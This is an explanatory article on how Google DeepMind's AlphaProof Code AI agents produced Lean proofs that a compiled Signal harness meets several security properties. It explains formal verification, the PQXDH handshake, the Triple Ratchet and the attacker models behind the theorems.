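# How Google DeepMind's Lean Proof Connects Signal's Security Guarantees to Machine Code

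## What DeepMind announced and what formal verification means

AlphaProof Code is a system of AI agents that write mathematical proofs about computer programs. On 10 November 2026, its developers announced that they had used it to prove that a compiled program containing the encryption code of the messaging service Signal provides several of the security guarantees in Signal's design. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the result on the blog of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), written by six researchers at DeepMind and three elsewhere in Google, gave the technical account the same day.

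The Signal protocol is a set of rules by which two devices agree on secret keys and encrypt the messages between them. Signal uses it, and WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger use variants of it. Signal's own implementation is libsignal, a library written mostly in the programming language Rust. A library runs only when a program calls it, so the researchers built a small command-line program, libsignal-cli, to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages through libsignal. The proofs are about the compiled form of this harness program. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab editorial team, 2026) reports that the team compiled libsignal version 0.105.4 and a companion library named spqr with the standard Rust compiler for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov,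 2026) puts the verified code at about 560 kilobytes, or 140,000 machine instructions.

The proved properties include the secrecy and authenticity of messages, the safety of old messages after keys are stolen, and the recovery of secrecy some time after such a theft. The agents found no new flaw in the code they covered, but that code is much less than all of Signal, which some headlines did not make clear. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) more carefully reports that the work did not verify all of libsignal and left out key generation. The work also left out group chats and the phone apps.

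### A specification, a proof and a checker

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. The idea goes back to work by Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s. It requires a specification, a proof and a checker. The specification states the property in a formal language, along with every definition the statement uses. The proof derives the property step by step from a description of the system. The checker, nowadays a computer program, confirms that each step follows from what came before.

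Most software relies instead on testing, bug hunting and people reading each other's code. A textbook example, unrelated to Signal's code, shows what testing can miss. Suppose a function returns a whole number's distance from zero, so that both 5 and −5 give 5. It flips the sign of any negative input. The programmer tries it on 0, 37, −5,000 and a million random values, and the answer is right every time.

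Computers often store a whole number in 32 bits, which can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Flipping the sign of the lowest value should give 2,147,483,648, but that is one too large to fit, and on common processors the result wraps around to −2,147,483,648. The function therefore returns a negative distance for exactly one of its roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. A million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting that input.

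Now suppose the programmer tries to prove that the result is zero or more for every 32-bit input. Inputs of zero or more come back unchanged, so they satisfy the claim. For a negative input *x*, the programmer has to show that −*x* fits into 32 bits. This is false for the lowest value, so the proof fails at the input that causes the bug. A tester could run this function on all 4.3 billion inputs. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, too many to test, and a messaging program has to handle any sequence of messages an attacker might send.

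Stuck proofs of this kind have exposed bugs in working software. *Lean*, the notes to an MIT lecture (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), gives the example of Cedar, a system Amazon Web Services uses to decide who may access what. Cedar's engineers modelled it formally and found four bugs that testing had missed, each at a point where they could not prove a required step.

Untested inputs matter more in security than elsewhere because attackers look for them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published three weeks before DeepMind's announcement, observes that AI now finds and exploits bugs with ease, and concludes that defenders need ways to prove that bugs are absent. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly argue that finding and fixing bugs quickly has inherent limits, even when defenders have advanced AI, whereas a proof rules out every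 bug or attack that would violate the stated properties. Attacks that violate a property nobody wrote down remain possible.

### Lean and its kernel

DeepMind's agents wrote their proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check). Programs, statements about them and proofs of those statements all use the same notation. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, stresses that this removes the need to translate between definitions and proofs.

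A one-line theorem about the one-time pad, one of the simplest ciphers, illustrates the idea. The sender combines each bit of the message with one bit of a secret key using "exclusive or", which gives true when the two bits differ and false when they match. The theorem is a teaching example from Freer and Subramanian and is not part of DeepMind's proofs. A slightly altered version for a single bit reads as follows.

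```lean
theorem round_trip (m k : Bool) :
    Bool.xor (Bool.xor m k) k = m := by
  cases m <;> cases k <;> rfl
```

- `theorem` announces a statement that comes with a proof, and `round_trip` is the name its writer chose for it.
- `(m k : Bool)` introduces a message bit `m` and a key bit `k`. `Bool` is the type with just two values, true and false. The theorem assumes nothing more about the two bits, so it covers every message and every key.
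- The colon after the bracket separates these ingredients from the claim.
- `Bool.xor m k` is the encrypted bit. The outer `Bool.xor` combines that bit with the same key a second time, and `= m` states that the original message comes back.
- `:= by` marks the point where the statement ends and the proof begins.
- `cases m` splits the problem in two, one case with `m` true and one with `m` false. The sign `<;>` applies the next command to every case now open, so `cases k` makes four cases out of two.
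- `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", closes each of the four by computing both sides of the equation and arriving at the same value.

A one-bit pad has only four cases, which are easy to test by hand, so the proof gains nothing over testing. Freer and Subramanian then move to a pad of *n* bits, where *n* is a variable. One short proof then covers messages of every length, which no finite set of tests can do.

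Commands such as `cases` and `rfl` are small programs called tactics. They produce a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, but they do not determine whether a theorem holds. In that logic, every statement is a type, just as `Bool` is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks that the proof term has the right type. Freer and Subramanian put the standard kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. Other people have written separate checkers, including Nanoda, which is written in Rust, so a mistake in the kernel would have to recur in an independent program to go unnoticed.

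This division of labour is why it makes sense to let an AI write proofs. The search for a proof need not be reliable, because the kernel rejects any invalid term, whether the error came from a buggy tactic or a language model. When Schneier (2026) reported the news on his security blog in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, a reader, Clive Robinson, asked about the more than six million lines of Lean: "Who is going to read it all?" The kernel checks it all, while people need to read the specifications, which are far shorter.

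People do need to read the theorem statements, because the kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its writer intended. If exclusive or were replaced with a "cipher" that ignores the key and returns the message unchanged, encrypting twice would still return the original message. The corresponding round-trip theorem would therefore still be true, and the kernel would accept its proof, because the theorem covers only recovery of the message, not secrecy. Freer and Subramanian call this danger specification risk and leave it to the human reader to guard against. According to the passage of DeepMind's announcement that Schneier quotes, researchers and a mix of AI models drafted the project's specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.

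### Design, source code and machine code

"Verified" can describe a protocol's design, its source code, or its machine code. The design specifies who sends what to whom and how each side computes its keys. Programmers write source code to carry out the design. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, a list of elementary instructions and the only one of the three that a processor runs.

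Most of the earlier formal work on messaging protocols covered designs. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) cites the 2016 analysis of Signal by Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, which proved properties of the protocol without examining the software on people's phones. Even when the proof of a design is flawless, a programmer can leave out a step that the design requires, as has happened in libsignal. To test their system, DeepMind's researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a test build. Antipov reports that one of them had broken the check of a public key when two parties reconnected.

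A proof about the source code catches an omission like that one, but it can miss a compiler error that turns correct Rust into incorrect instructions, because source-level proofs usually assume that the compiler is correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason why the security firm Zellic proves its theorems about compiled programs. Leip also notes that the same method works for any compiler and any source language, and for machine code written by hand for speed. Anthropic's project also worked on compiled code, in 123 open-source libraries. Several groups were therefore working at this level by November 2026, and DeepMind's result differs from the others in the kind of theorem it proved about the instructions.

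Proofs about machine code also have limits. They rely on a description of the processor, so a chip that departs from it can still misbehave. DeepMind's proofs do not cover secrets that leak through the time a computation takes or the power it draws. The result applies directly to only one build, because a different compiler version or type of processor means different instructions. And if the protocol itself were insecure, instructions proven to follow it faithfully would be insecure in the same way.

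For that reason DeepMind's proofs run through all the levels. The top level is a security theorem about the protocol and an attacker, for instance that someone who steals today's keys cannot read last month's messages. The theorem holds only for participants who follow the protocol, so the next level specifies what the harness program sends and stores in response to each input. The proofs must then show that the program's 140,000 instructions produce this behaviour. They rely on a model of the processor, the machine-code semantics, which defines how each instruction in AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors, changes memory and registers (the processor's own small storage slots). The kernel checks the proofs that connect these levels, but people have to take the specifications and the processor model, about 26,000 lines together, on trust.

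### Signal's response

VPNLab quotes Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, as saying that the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the privacy guarantees of Signal's code. "Even greater" implies that Signal was already confident. It had some grounds to be, since people had already done formal verification of Signal without AI, and the project drew in part on that work.

Signal also has a stake in this kind of verification. In April 2026, according to de Moura, it joined the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, in announcing Signal Shot, a separate public project to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. Outsiders don't have to rely on Kret's confidence alone, because DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs, and anyone with enough computing power can run them through the kernel again.

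## How the Signal protocol makes and renews its keys

Each message in a one-to-one Signal chat gets its own encryption key. Both phones have to compute the same keys without sending them, since others may be listening on the network. First, a handshake called PQXDH gives the phones a shared secret, even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then derives message keys from that secret and keeps mixing in new secrets for as long as the chat lasts. The security properties that DeepMind's agents proved mostly concern what an attacker can learn about these keys.

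### What the keys have to protect

Cryptographers usually call the two parties Alice and Bob. Confidentiality means nobody else can read what they send. Authenticity means any message Bob's phone accepts as Alice's came from her and arrived unchanged. Both should hold even if an attacker controls the network and can drop, reorder and insert messages.

Two further properties limit the damage when someone steals keys from a phone. Forward secrecy keeps messages sent before the theft secret, and post-compromise security makes the session secure again some time after the theft. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) describes the two as mirror images. Handshake secrecy covers only the first shared secret, which an outsider cannot learn even after stealing certain other keys. The formal definitions of these properties specify which keys the attacker may steal,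 and when.

Forward secrecy protects encrypted messages that an attacker recorded earlier, but only if the phone has erased the old keys. Recovering deleted data from storage is a hard problem that *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) leaves outside its scope. Forward secrecy also does not protect the chat history stored on a phone, which a thief can read directly.

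### Shared secrets and recorded traffic

Signal gets most of its shared secrets from Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In a textbook version with small numbers, everyone knows the numbers 3 and 17. Alice picks 4 as her private key, raises 3 to that power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 13. Bob picks 6 and gets 15 in the same way. They send each other 13 and 15, their public keys. Alice then raises 15 to the power of 4, and Bob raises 13 to the power of 6. After dividing by 17, both get a remainder of 16, which neither of them sent.

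An eavesdropper could find these private keys by trying every number up to 16. Signal uses points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the private key from the public one, though a large enough quantum computer could.

An attacker with access to the network can copy the public keys and encrypted messages that cross it and store them until a quantum computer is available. If that happens in, say, fifteen years, the attacker can compute the private keys from the stored public ones, rebuild the shared secrets and read the old messages. Switching to better encryption then would not protect those messages, because the attacker would already have copies. Cryptographers call this attack "harvest now, decrypt later", and it is the reason Signal added post-quantum cryptography before anyone needed it against a live attack.

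The addition is a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM. The receiver makes a key pair and publishes one half, the encapsulation key. The sender's phone uses that key and fresh random numbers to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext. Only someone with the private half can recover the secret from the ciphertext. Signal uses ML-KEM, a US government standard based on a design called Kyber. ML-KEM's security relies on a problem about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) that experts believe is hard even for quantum computers.

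The protocol uses a key derivation function (KDF) to combine secrets. The KDF turns its inputs into a new key that looks random to anyone who lacks one of the secret inputs, and nobody can feasibly recover the inputs from the key.

### The PQXDH handshake

Kret and Schmidt (2023), in *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol*, describe how Alice can start a chat while Bob's phone is switched off. Bob's phone has to upload some public keys to Signal's server in advance:

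- IK<sub>B</sub>, Bob's long-term identity key.
- SPK<sub>B</sub>, the "signed prekey", which the phone replaces every week or month or so.
- A stock of one-time prekeys, each for use in a single handshake. OPK<sub>B</sub> stands for the one that Alice receives.
- A stock of one-time KEM keys, plus a "last-resort" KEM key for when the stock runs out. PQPK<sub>B</sub> stands for whichever of these Alice receives.

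Bob's phone signs SPK<sub>B</sub> and all the KEM keys with the private half of IK<sub>B</sub>. Alice's phone fetches one key of each kind, checks the signatures and stops if any is invalid. Without signatures, a malicious server could give Alice its own prekeys, later steal Bob's identity key and then compute the session's secret.

Alice's phone now generates a key pair, EK<sub>A</sub>, for this handshake only. It runs the KEM on PQPK<sub>B</sub>, which yields a shared secret SS and a ciphertext CT. It also computes up to four Diffie-Hellman values, each from one of Alice's private keys and one of Bob's public keys. IK<sub>A</sub> is Alice's identity key.

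| Value | Alice's key | Bob's key | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DH1 | IK<sub>A</sub> | SPK<sub>B</sub> | Ties the secret to Alice's identity |
| DH2 | EK<sub>A</sub> | IK<sub>B</sub> | Ties the secret to Bob's identity |
| DH3 | EK<sub>A</sub> | SPK<sub>B</sub> | Adds a secret that the identity keys alone cannot reveal |
| DH4 | EK<sub>A</sub> | OPK<sub>B</sub> | Adds a secret that depends on a key Bob uses only once |

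The session key SK combines them all:

SK = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS)

The sign ‖ means the phone joins the values end to end. SK is 32 bytes long. If the server has run out of one-time prekeys, the phone leaves out DH4.

Alice's phone deletes the private half of EK<sub>A</sub>, the four Diffie-Hellman values and SS. It sends Bob the public halves of IK<sub>A</sub> and EK<sub>A</sub>, the ciphertext CT, a note of which prekeys it used and a first encrypted message. When Bob's phone comes online, it computes the same four values from its own private keys and Alice's public ones, recovers SS from CT and derives the same SK. It then tries to decrypt the message. The encryption also covers both identity keys as "associated data", so decryption fails if the two phones have different identity keys for Alice or Bob. If decryption succeeds, Bob's phone deletes the one-time private keys it used.

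An attacker with a quantum computer could recover all four Diffie-Hellman values from recorded traffic but would still lack SS. If someone found a flaw in ML-KEM, which is much newer than Diffie-Hellman, the other four values would still protect SK against attackers with ordinary computers.

If Bob's keys are stolen, the safety of SK depends on whether the handshake used a one-time key. If it used one of either kind, and Bob's phone deleted it, an attacker who later steals everything else on the phone cannot recover SK with an ordinary computer. Only a one-time KEM key protects SK against a theft followed by a quantum attack. If the handshake used only the last-resort key, SK is at risk for as long as Bob's phone keeps the private half of that key.

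Authentication comes from DH1 and DH2. Only Bob or someone with Alice's private identity key can compute DH1. Bob could therefore have faked the whole exchange, so a record of it does not prove to outsiders that Alice took part. Signal wants this kind of deniability. Authentication still relies on elliptic curves alone, partly because Kret and Schmidt regard post-quantum authentication that keeps deniability as an open research problem. This gap is less urgent than the one that ML-KEM closes, because an attacker cannot impersonate Alice in a handshake that has already ended and would need a quantum computer at the time of the handshake.

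The formula also doesn't verify that IK<sub>B</sub> belongs to Bob. Alice and Bob have to check that themselves, for instance by scanning a QR code on each other's phones. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) used Verifpal, a teaching tool for analysing protocols, to model three messages sent with Signal's older handshake, which has no KEM. When the attacker could swap the identity keys, all three messages lost confidentiality and authenticity. Otherwise, all three stayed confidential, even after both long-term keys leaked at the end. The only failure was the authenticity of Alice's first message, which Bob cannot fully confirm until he has replied and heard back, because the handshake lets Alice write to him while he is offline.

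### The Double Ratchet

If the phones used SK for every message, anyone who stole it could read the whole conversation. So they use SK only as a starting point and keep replacing the keys they derive from it. This process is called a ratchet, after the gear that turns only one way, because the phones can compute new keys from old ones but can't work backward to recover the old ones. Signal's Double Ratchet combines two of these ratchets.

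The first is the symmetric-key ratchet, which gives each message its own key. Each phone keeps a secret called a chain key, CK, for sending and another for receiving. Alice's sending chain matches Bob's receiving chain. For each message, the phone computes two values from the current chain key:

MK = HMAC(CK, 1)  
CK<sub>next</sub> = HMAC(CK, 2)

HMAC is a hash function that takes a key, here CK. The constants 1 and 2 make the two results differ. The phone uses the message key MK for one message, then deletes it along with the old chain key and keeps only CK<sub>next</sub>. Someone who steals CK<sub>next</sub> can compute every later key in the chain but none of the earlier ones. This ratchet provides forward secrecy, but it does not restore secrecy after a key is stolen.

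Messages sometimes arrive late or out of order. Each one carries its number in the chain, so the receiving phone can skip ahead and store the keys of missing messages. An attacker who recorded a missing message on the network and then steals the phone can read that message with its stored key, but no others, because the phone derives no other keys from it. Perrin and colleagues recommend that phones delete stored keys after a while and limit how many they hold, for instance to 1,000.

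Recovery comes from the second mechanism, the Diffie-Hellman ratchet. Each phone has a temporary ratchet key pair and attaches the public half to every message it sends. Both phones also keep a root key, RK, whose first value comes from SK. A turn of the ratchet mixes a new Diffie-Hellman value into the root key:

(RK<sub>new</sub>, CK) = KDF(RK, DH(own private key, other side's public key))

Each turn of this ratchet outputs a new root key and the first chain key of a new chain. When Alice's phone receives a ratchet key it has not seen before, it turns the ratchet twice. The first turn uses her current private key and produces the receiving chain she needs to read Bob's message. Her phone then generates a new key pair and turns the ratchet again to get a new sending chain. Her next message carries the new public key to Bob, whose phone does the same, and the process repeats as long as they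 keep replying to each other.

The first turn needs a ratchet key from Bob before he has written anything, so Alice's phone uses his signed prekey from the handshake. A step like this is easy to leave out of a formal model. Said and Morio (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, compared the running Signal Desktop app with a formal model of the protocol that they had adapted from earlier work. Their monitoring tool at first rejected the app's behaviour because the model left out this turn.

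### The post-quantum ratchet

The Double Ratchet does not recover from the theft of a root key if the attacker can break elliptic curves. Such an attacker reads each new public ratchet key off the network, computes the matching private key and derives the next root key. The KEM secret in PQXDH does not prevent this, because it is used only once, at the start, and someone who has the current root key no longer needs it.

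Signal therefore began rolling out a further ratchet in October 2025, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet (SPQR), which regularly produces fresh secrets with ML-KEM. The main difficulty is the size of the data that phones must exchange. A Diffie-Hellman public key takes 32 bytes, while the version of ML-KEM in SPQR needs an encapsulation key of 1,184 bytes and a ciphertext of 1,088. Attaching those to every message would use too much mobile data. If phones attached them only occasionally, an attacker could recognise the unusually large messages and block just those.

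SPQR instead cuts the data into small chunks and attaches one to each message. It uses an erasure code, which can turn ten chunks into a very long series of chunks, any ten of which are enough to rebuild the original data, so no particular message has to arrive. According to *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* (Schmidt, 2025), an attacker would have to block more than 99.9% of all messages to stop the exchange, and the users would notice.

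The exchange proceeds in epochs, each of which yields one new secret:

1. Alice's phone generates an ML-KEM key pair and sends a 64-byte header, which contains a small part of the encapsulation key and a hash of the whole.
2. From the header alone, Bob's phone can compute the new secret and the first 960 bytes of the ciphertext. It starts sending them while Alice's phone sends the rest of the encapsulation key.
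3. Once Bob's phone has the whole key and knows that Alice's has the first part of the ciphertext, it computes and sends the last 128 bytes.
4. Alice's phone recovers the secret from the ciphertext. Both phones mix it into a root key that belongs to SPQR alone and start new chains. In the next epoch, Bob's phone generates the key pair.

Schmidt counts 3 messages for the header, 36 for the rest of the key, 30 for the first part of the ciphertext and 5 for the last, assuming 32-byte chunks and some added authentication data. An epoch therefore takes at least 39 messages from one side and 35 from the other. Signal could have sped this up by starting several epochs at once, but Connell and Schmidt report that in their team's simulations, such designs generally exposed more messages to a single theft, because a phone with several unfinished epochs holds the private keys for all of them.

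The Triple Ratchet is the Double Ratchet and SPQR running side by side. At the start, the phones expand SK into two separate keys, one for each. For every message, each ratchet supplies a message key, and the phone combines the two:

MK = KDF(MK<sub>EC</sub>, MK<sub>PQ</sub>)

MK<sub>EC</sub> comes from the Double Ratchet, which uses elliptic curves, and MK<sub>PQ</sub> comes from SPQR. An attacker needs both keys to compute MK, so a message stays secret as long as either ratchet remains secure.

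The first message of a session may be encrypted without a key from SPQR, because the other phone might run an older version of the app. If the reply shows that both phones support SPQR, they use it for the rest of the session. An attacker on the network can't make the phones stop using SPQR, because each message's authentication code also covers the SPQR data.

### Six messages and one theft

This invented chat illustrates these rules and does not come from DeepMind's proofs. Alice and Bob have just completed a handshake, and both phones support SPQR. An attacker records everything they send. Right after message 3, the attacker copies the session keys from Alice's phone and then loses access to it. The last column assumes that the attacker keeps the recordings until a quantum computer is available.

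| Message | From | With an ordinary computer | With a later quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Secret | Secret |
| 2 | Bob | Secret | Secret |
| 3 | Alice | Secret | Secret |
| *Theft of Alice's keys* | | | |
| 4 | Alice | Exposed | Exposed |
| 5 | Bob | Exposed | Exposed |
| 6 | Alice | Secret | Exposed |

The stolen copy contains the current root key, the current chain keys, the private half of Alice's current ratchet key and the state of SPQR. It does not contain the keys of messages 1 to 3, because Alice's phone has deleted them, and the attacker cannot run the chains backwards to recover them. The stolen ratchet key reveals the Diffie-Hellman value behind Alice's current sending chain, but the KDF combined that value with an older root key, which her phone has also deleted. A quantum computer would not help, because the first root key came from SK, and SK depends on the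 KEM secret SS.

Alice sends message 4 before Bob has replied, so her phone takes the next key from the same chain. The attacker has that chain key and can do the same.

Message 5 carries a new ratchet key from Bob, but this alone does not stop the attacker from reading later messages. Bob's phone combined its new private key with Alice's old public key, so the attacker can compute the same value from Alice's stolen private key and Bob's new public key, which is readable on the network. The attacker also has the root key, so they can compute the new chain.

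When message 5 arrives, Alice's phone generates a key pair that did not exist at the time of the theft. It combines the new private key with Bob's new public key and uses the result to encrypt message 6. The attacker has seen only the two public keys, and an ordinary computer cannot work out the private keys from them. From message 6 on, the Double Ratchet is secure again in both directions.

Recovery therefore took one message from Bob with a new ratchet key and one reply from Alice. If Bob had never written back, every further message from Alice would have been exposed too. Recovery may not require anyone to type a message, because read receipts can also advance the ratchet. Said and Morio observed that Signal Desktop sends these receipts through the Double Ratchet, just as it sends messages. WhatsApp Web sends its receipts outside the ratchet, so a WhatsApp session may take longer to recover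 from a theft.

Message 6 has no protection against the quantum computer. The attacker can compute Alice's new private key from its public half, and six messages were far too few for SPQR to complete an epoch. The first epoch to finish will not help either, because Alice's phone generated its KEM key pair when it sent message 1, so the private half was among the stolen keys. Bob's phone generates the key pair for the second epoch, so the attacker does not have the private half. Perrin and colleagues state the general rule that this kind of recovery takes two new secrets. Schmidt counts at least 148 messages for two full epochs. The actual number depends on how evenly Alice and Bob take turns, and it has no upper limit if one of them stops replying.

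All this assumes the attacker only listens after the theft. An attacker who interferes can use the stolen keys to impersonate each party to the other, replace their ratchet keys with the attacker's, and stay in the session indefinitely. Malware that makes a phone's random numbers predictable has a similar effect, because the attacker can then predict each new private key.

A thief who also takes Alice's long-term identity key can start a new session in her name. Signal allows several sessions between the same two people because they may change phones or lose data. Bob's phone would therefore accept the new session as Alice's. Said and Morio's model of Signal reproduced this known attack. Even if one session recovers from a theft, as in the example, the conversation as a whole remains open to the attacker until Alice replaces her identity key.

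## The security theorems and the two kinds of attacker they assume

In the six-message chat above, message 6 was secret from an attacker with an ordinary computer but exposed to one with a quantum computer. A theorem about secrecy must therefore define its attacker. DeepMind's project used two mathematical models. In the symbolic model, the attacker can combine messages only by a fixed list of rules, and the primitives (building blocks such as ciphers and key exchanges) have no flaws. In the computational model, the attacker can run any program for a limited time, and the theorem puts an upper bound on the program's chance of success.

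VPNLab counts ten proven theorems. Press reports do not list all ten, but together they identify six properties:

| Property | Part of the protocol | Model | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the handshake | PQXDH | Symbolic | Has a quantum computer in the future |
| Authentication of the handshake | PQXDH | Not reported | Not reported |
| Confidentiality of messages | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Has an ordinary computer |
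| Authenticity of messages | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Has an ordinary computer |
| Forward secrecy | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Has an ordinary computer |
| Post-compromise security | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Has an ordinary computer and does not interfere with the next key update |

Most of the table follows EconoTimes. Handshake authentication and the condition on post-compromise security come from *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats…* (anoni.net community, 2026). A row does not necessarily correspond to exactly one theorem. Anoni.net also refers to a set of symbolic theorems, so handshake secrecy is probably not the only one.

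### What the attacker may steal

The attacker in DeepMind's paper controls the network and Signal's servers. According to anoni.net, this attacker may also steal long-term keys or one party's entire state, which is everything its program has stored.

If a theorem allowed every theft at every moment, it would be false. The thief in the six-message chat could read message 4 because they held the same keys as Alice's phone, and no protocol can keep a message secret from someone who has the key to it. The definitions therefore have to exclude attacks that nothing could prevent. Simplified textbook versions, which are not the project's own Lean definitions, look like this for a message *m* from Alice to Bob:

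- **Confidentiality:** if the attacker steals nothing, they do not learn *m*.
- **Forward secrecy:** if the attacker steals keys only after both phones have deleted the key to *m*, they do not learn *m*.
- **Post-compromise security:** if the attacker stole keys earlier, but the phones have since completed a key update without interference, the attacker does not learn *m*.
- **Authenticity:** if Bob's phone accepts *m* as Alice's, and the attacker has not stolen the session's current keys, then Alice's phone sent *m*.

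Excluding more attacks from a security definition makes the theorem easier to prove, but the theorem then guarantees less, so readers have to check what is excluded. The exclusion in the definition of post-compromise security matches a real limit of the protocol, because an attacker who interferes right after stealing secrets can stay in the session.

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob hold each other's real identity keys from the start. Without an assumption like this, the properties fail, as they did in Symbolic Software's analysis when the attacker could swap those keys.

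### The symbolic model

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced the symbolic model in the early 1980s. It represents a message as a term, a formula that records how someone made the message, and ignores the actual bits. A textbook version needs only a few kinds of term:

- pub(*x*) is the public key that belongs to the private key *x*.
- dh(*x*, pub(*y*)) is the Diffie-Hellman value of one private and one public key. Both sides get the same value, so dh(*x*, pub(*y*)) = dh(*y*, pub(*x*)).
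- kdf(*s*) is the key that the key derivation function makes from a secret *s*.
- enc(*k*, *m*) is the message *m* encrypted with the key *k*.

The attacker knows every term that crosses the network and can produce new ones by these rules:

- **Rule A:** from *x*, make pub(*x*). From *x* and pub(*y*), make dh(*x*, pub(*y*)).
- **Rule B:** from *s*, make kdf(*s*).
- **Rule C:** from *k* and *m*, make enc(*k*, *m*).
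- **Rule D:** from enc(*k*, *m*) and *k*, get *m*.

Only rule D takes a term apart. No rule recovers *x* from pub(*x*) or *s* from kdf(*s*), and recovering *m* from enc(*k*, *m*) requires the key *k*. Treating primitives as perfect means that the model gives the attacker no rule for exploiting a weakness in them.

As an illustration, take a protocol much simpler than Signal's. Alice has the private key *a* and Bob has *b*. Alice computes *k* = kdf(dh(*a*, pub(*b*))) and sends enc(*k*, *m*). The attacker records both public keys and the encrypted message, then steals *b* from Bob's phone. Three steps now lead to *m*:

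1. By rule A, the attacker combines *b* with pub(*a*) to make dh(*b*, pub(*a*)), which equals dh(*a*, pub(*b*)).
2. By rule B, they apply the key derivation function to that value and get *k*.
3. By rule D, they use *k* to open enc(*k*, *m*) and get *m*.

The derivation proves that this protocol lacks forward secrecy, because a theft after the message was sent still reveals it.

A single derivation proves that an attack exists, but proving secrecy requires showing that no derivation of any length ends in *m*. In the example, an attacker who steals nothing can get *m* only by rule D, which requires *k*. They can get *k* only by rule B, which requires the Diffie-Hellman value, and that value only by rule A, which requires *a* or *b*. Both appear on the network only inside pub(…), which no rule can open, so the attacker can never get *m*.

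This argument covers an attacker who only listens. An attacker who controls the network can also send messages, and the phones will respond to them. In the example, the attacker could generate a private key *e* and send Alice pub(*e*) as if it were Bob's public key. Alice would then encrypt *m* with a key that the attacker can compute from *e* and pub(*a*). A proof for a real protocol has to cover every such substitution, in any number of sessions.

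Some tools search through the substitutions. Verifpal, which Symbolic Software used to analyze Signal, replaces values in the protocol with ones the attacker knows. For each combination, it checks whether the attacker can derive a secret or forge a message. The number of combinations grows so fast that Verifpal at first never finished on the Signal model. A proof by induction avoids the search. It shows that a condition, such as "the attacker does not know *a* or *b*", holds at the start and that no single step by the attacker or a phone can break it. The condition then holds after any number of steps.

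Authenticity needs a different kind of statement because it is about who sent a message, not what the attacker knows. In the symbolic model, it is a claim about the order of events: whenever Bob's phone accepts *m* as Alice's, Alice's phone sent *m* earlier.

The symbolic model is good at exposing mistakes in a protocol's logic. EconoTimes reports that each of the two old bugs in DeepMind's test broke a symbolic theorem. Both bugs would have been dangerous even with perfect ciphers: one was the faulty key check mentioned earlier, and the other, according to Antipov, kept an insecure session state.

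### A quantum attacker in the symbolic model

The textbook rules above describe an attacker who cannot break elliptic curves. To represent a quantum computer, one can add another rule:

- **Rule Q:** from pub(*x*), get *x*.

This rule applies only to elliptic-curve keys. It does not cover the keys of ML-KEM, the post-quantum mechanism in PQXDH, because experts believe that even quantum computers cannot break them.

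A simplified PQXDH shows the effect. This version, again an illustration rather than the project's model, has one Diffie-Hellman value where the real handshake has up to four. The session key is SK = kdf(dh(*a*, pub(*b*)), SS), where SS is the shared secret from ML-KEM. The attacker has recorded both public keys and the ciphertext that carries SS. Rule Q gives them *a*, and rule A gives them the Diffie-Hellman value. But the key derivation function also needs SS, and only the private ML-KEM key on Bob's phone can recover SS from the ciphertext. No rule gives the attacker that key, so SK stays secret.

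If the attacker could use rule Q during the handshake, they could compute Bob's private identity key from the public one, sign their own ML-KEM key with it, and pass that key to Alice as Bob's. Alice's phone would then share SS with the attacker. Reports of DeepMind's theorem therefore describe a future quantum attacker, which fits the "harvest now, decrypt later" threat.

### Games and advantages

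The computational model works with actual strings of bits. Its attacker is any program that finishes within a given time, including programs nobody has thought of yet. The attacker always has some chance of success, because it could guess a 256-bit key on the first attempt. The theorems therefore put an upper bound on the probability that it succeeds.

Cryptographers define the probability through a game. A textbook game for the confidentiality of messages has four stages:

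1. A program called the challenger creates random keys for Alice and Bob and simulates their phones.
2. The attacker decides which messages the phones send and receive, and may steal any keys that the definition allows.
3. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The challenger flips a coin to choose one of them, and Alice's simulated phone encrypts it.
4. The attacker sees the result, continues as in stage 2 and finally guesses which message it was.

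The attacker can always win half the time by guessing at random. Their advantage is the distance from one half:

Adv(A) = | Pr[A guesses correctly] − ½ |

Here A is the attacker's program, and Pr stands for probability. A program that guesses at random has an advantage of 0. One that is right 50.5% of the time has an advantage of 0.005, and one that is always right has the maximum of 0.5.

The game is strict because the attacker chooses the messages. Suppose an encryption method leaked only whether the first letter was a vowel. The attacker could pick one message starting with A and another starting with B, and win every time. A small advantage therefore means the encryption hides every feature of the message except its length, which the game doesn't test because the two messages must be equally long.

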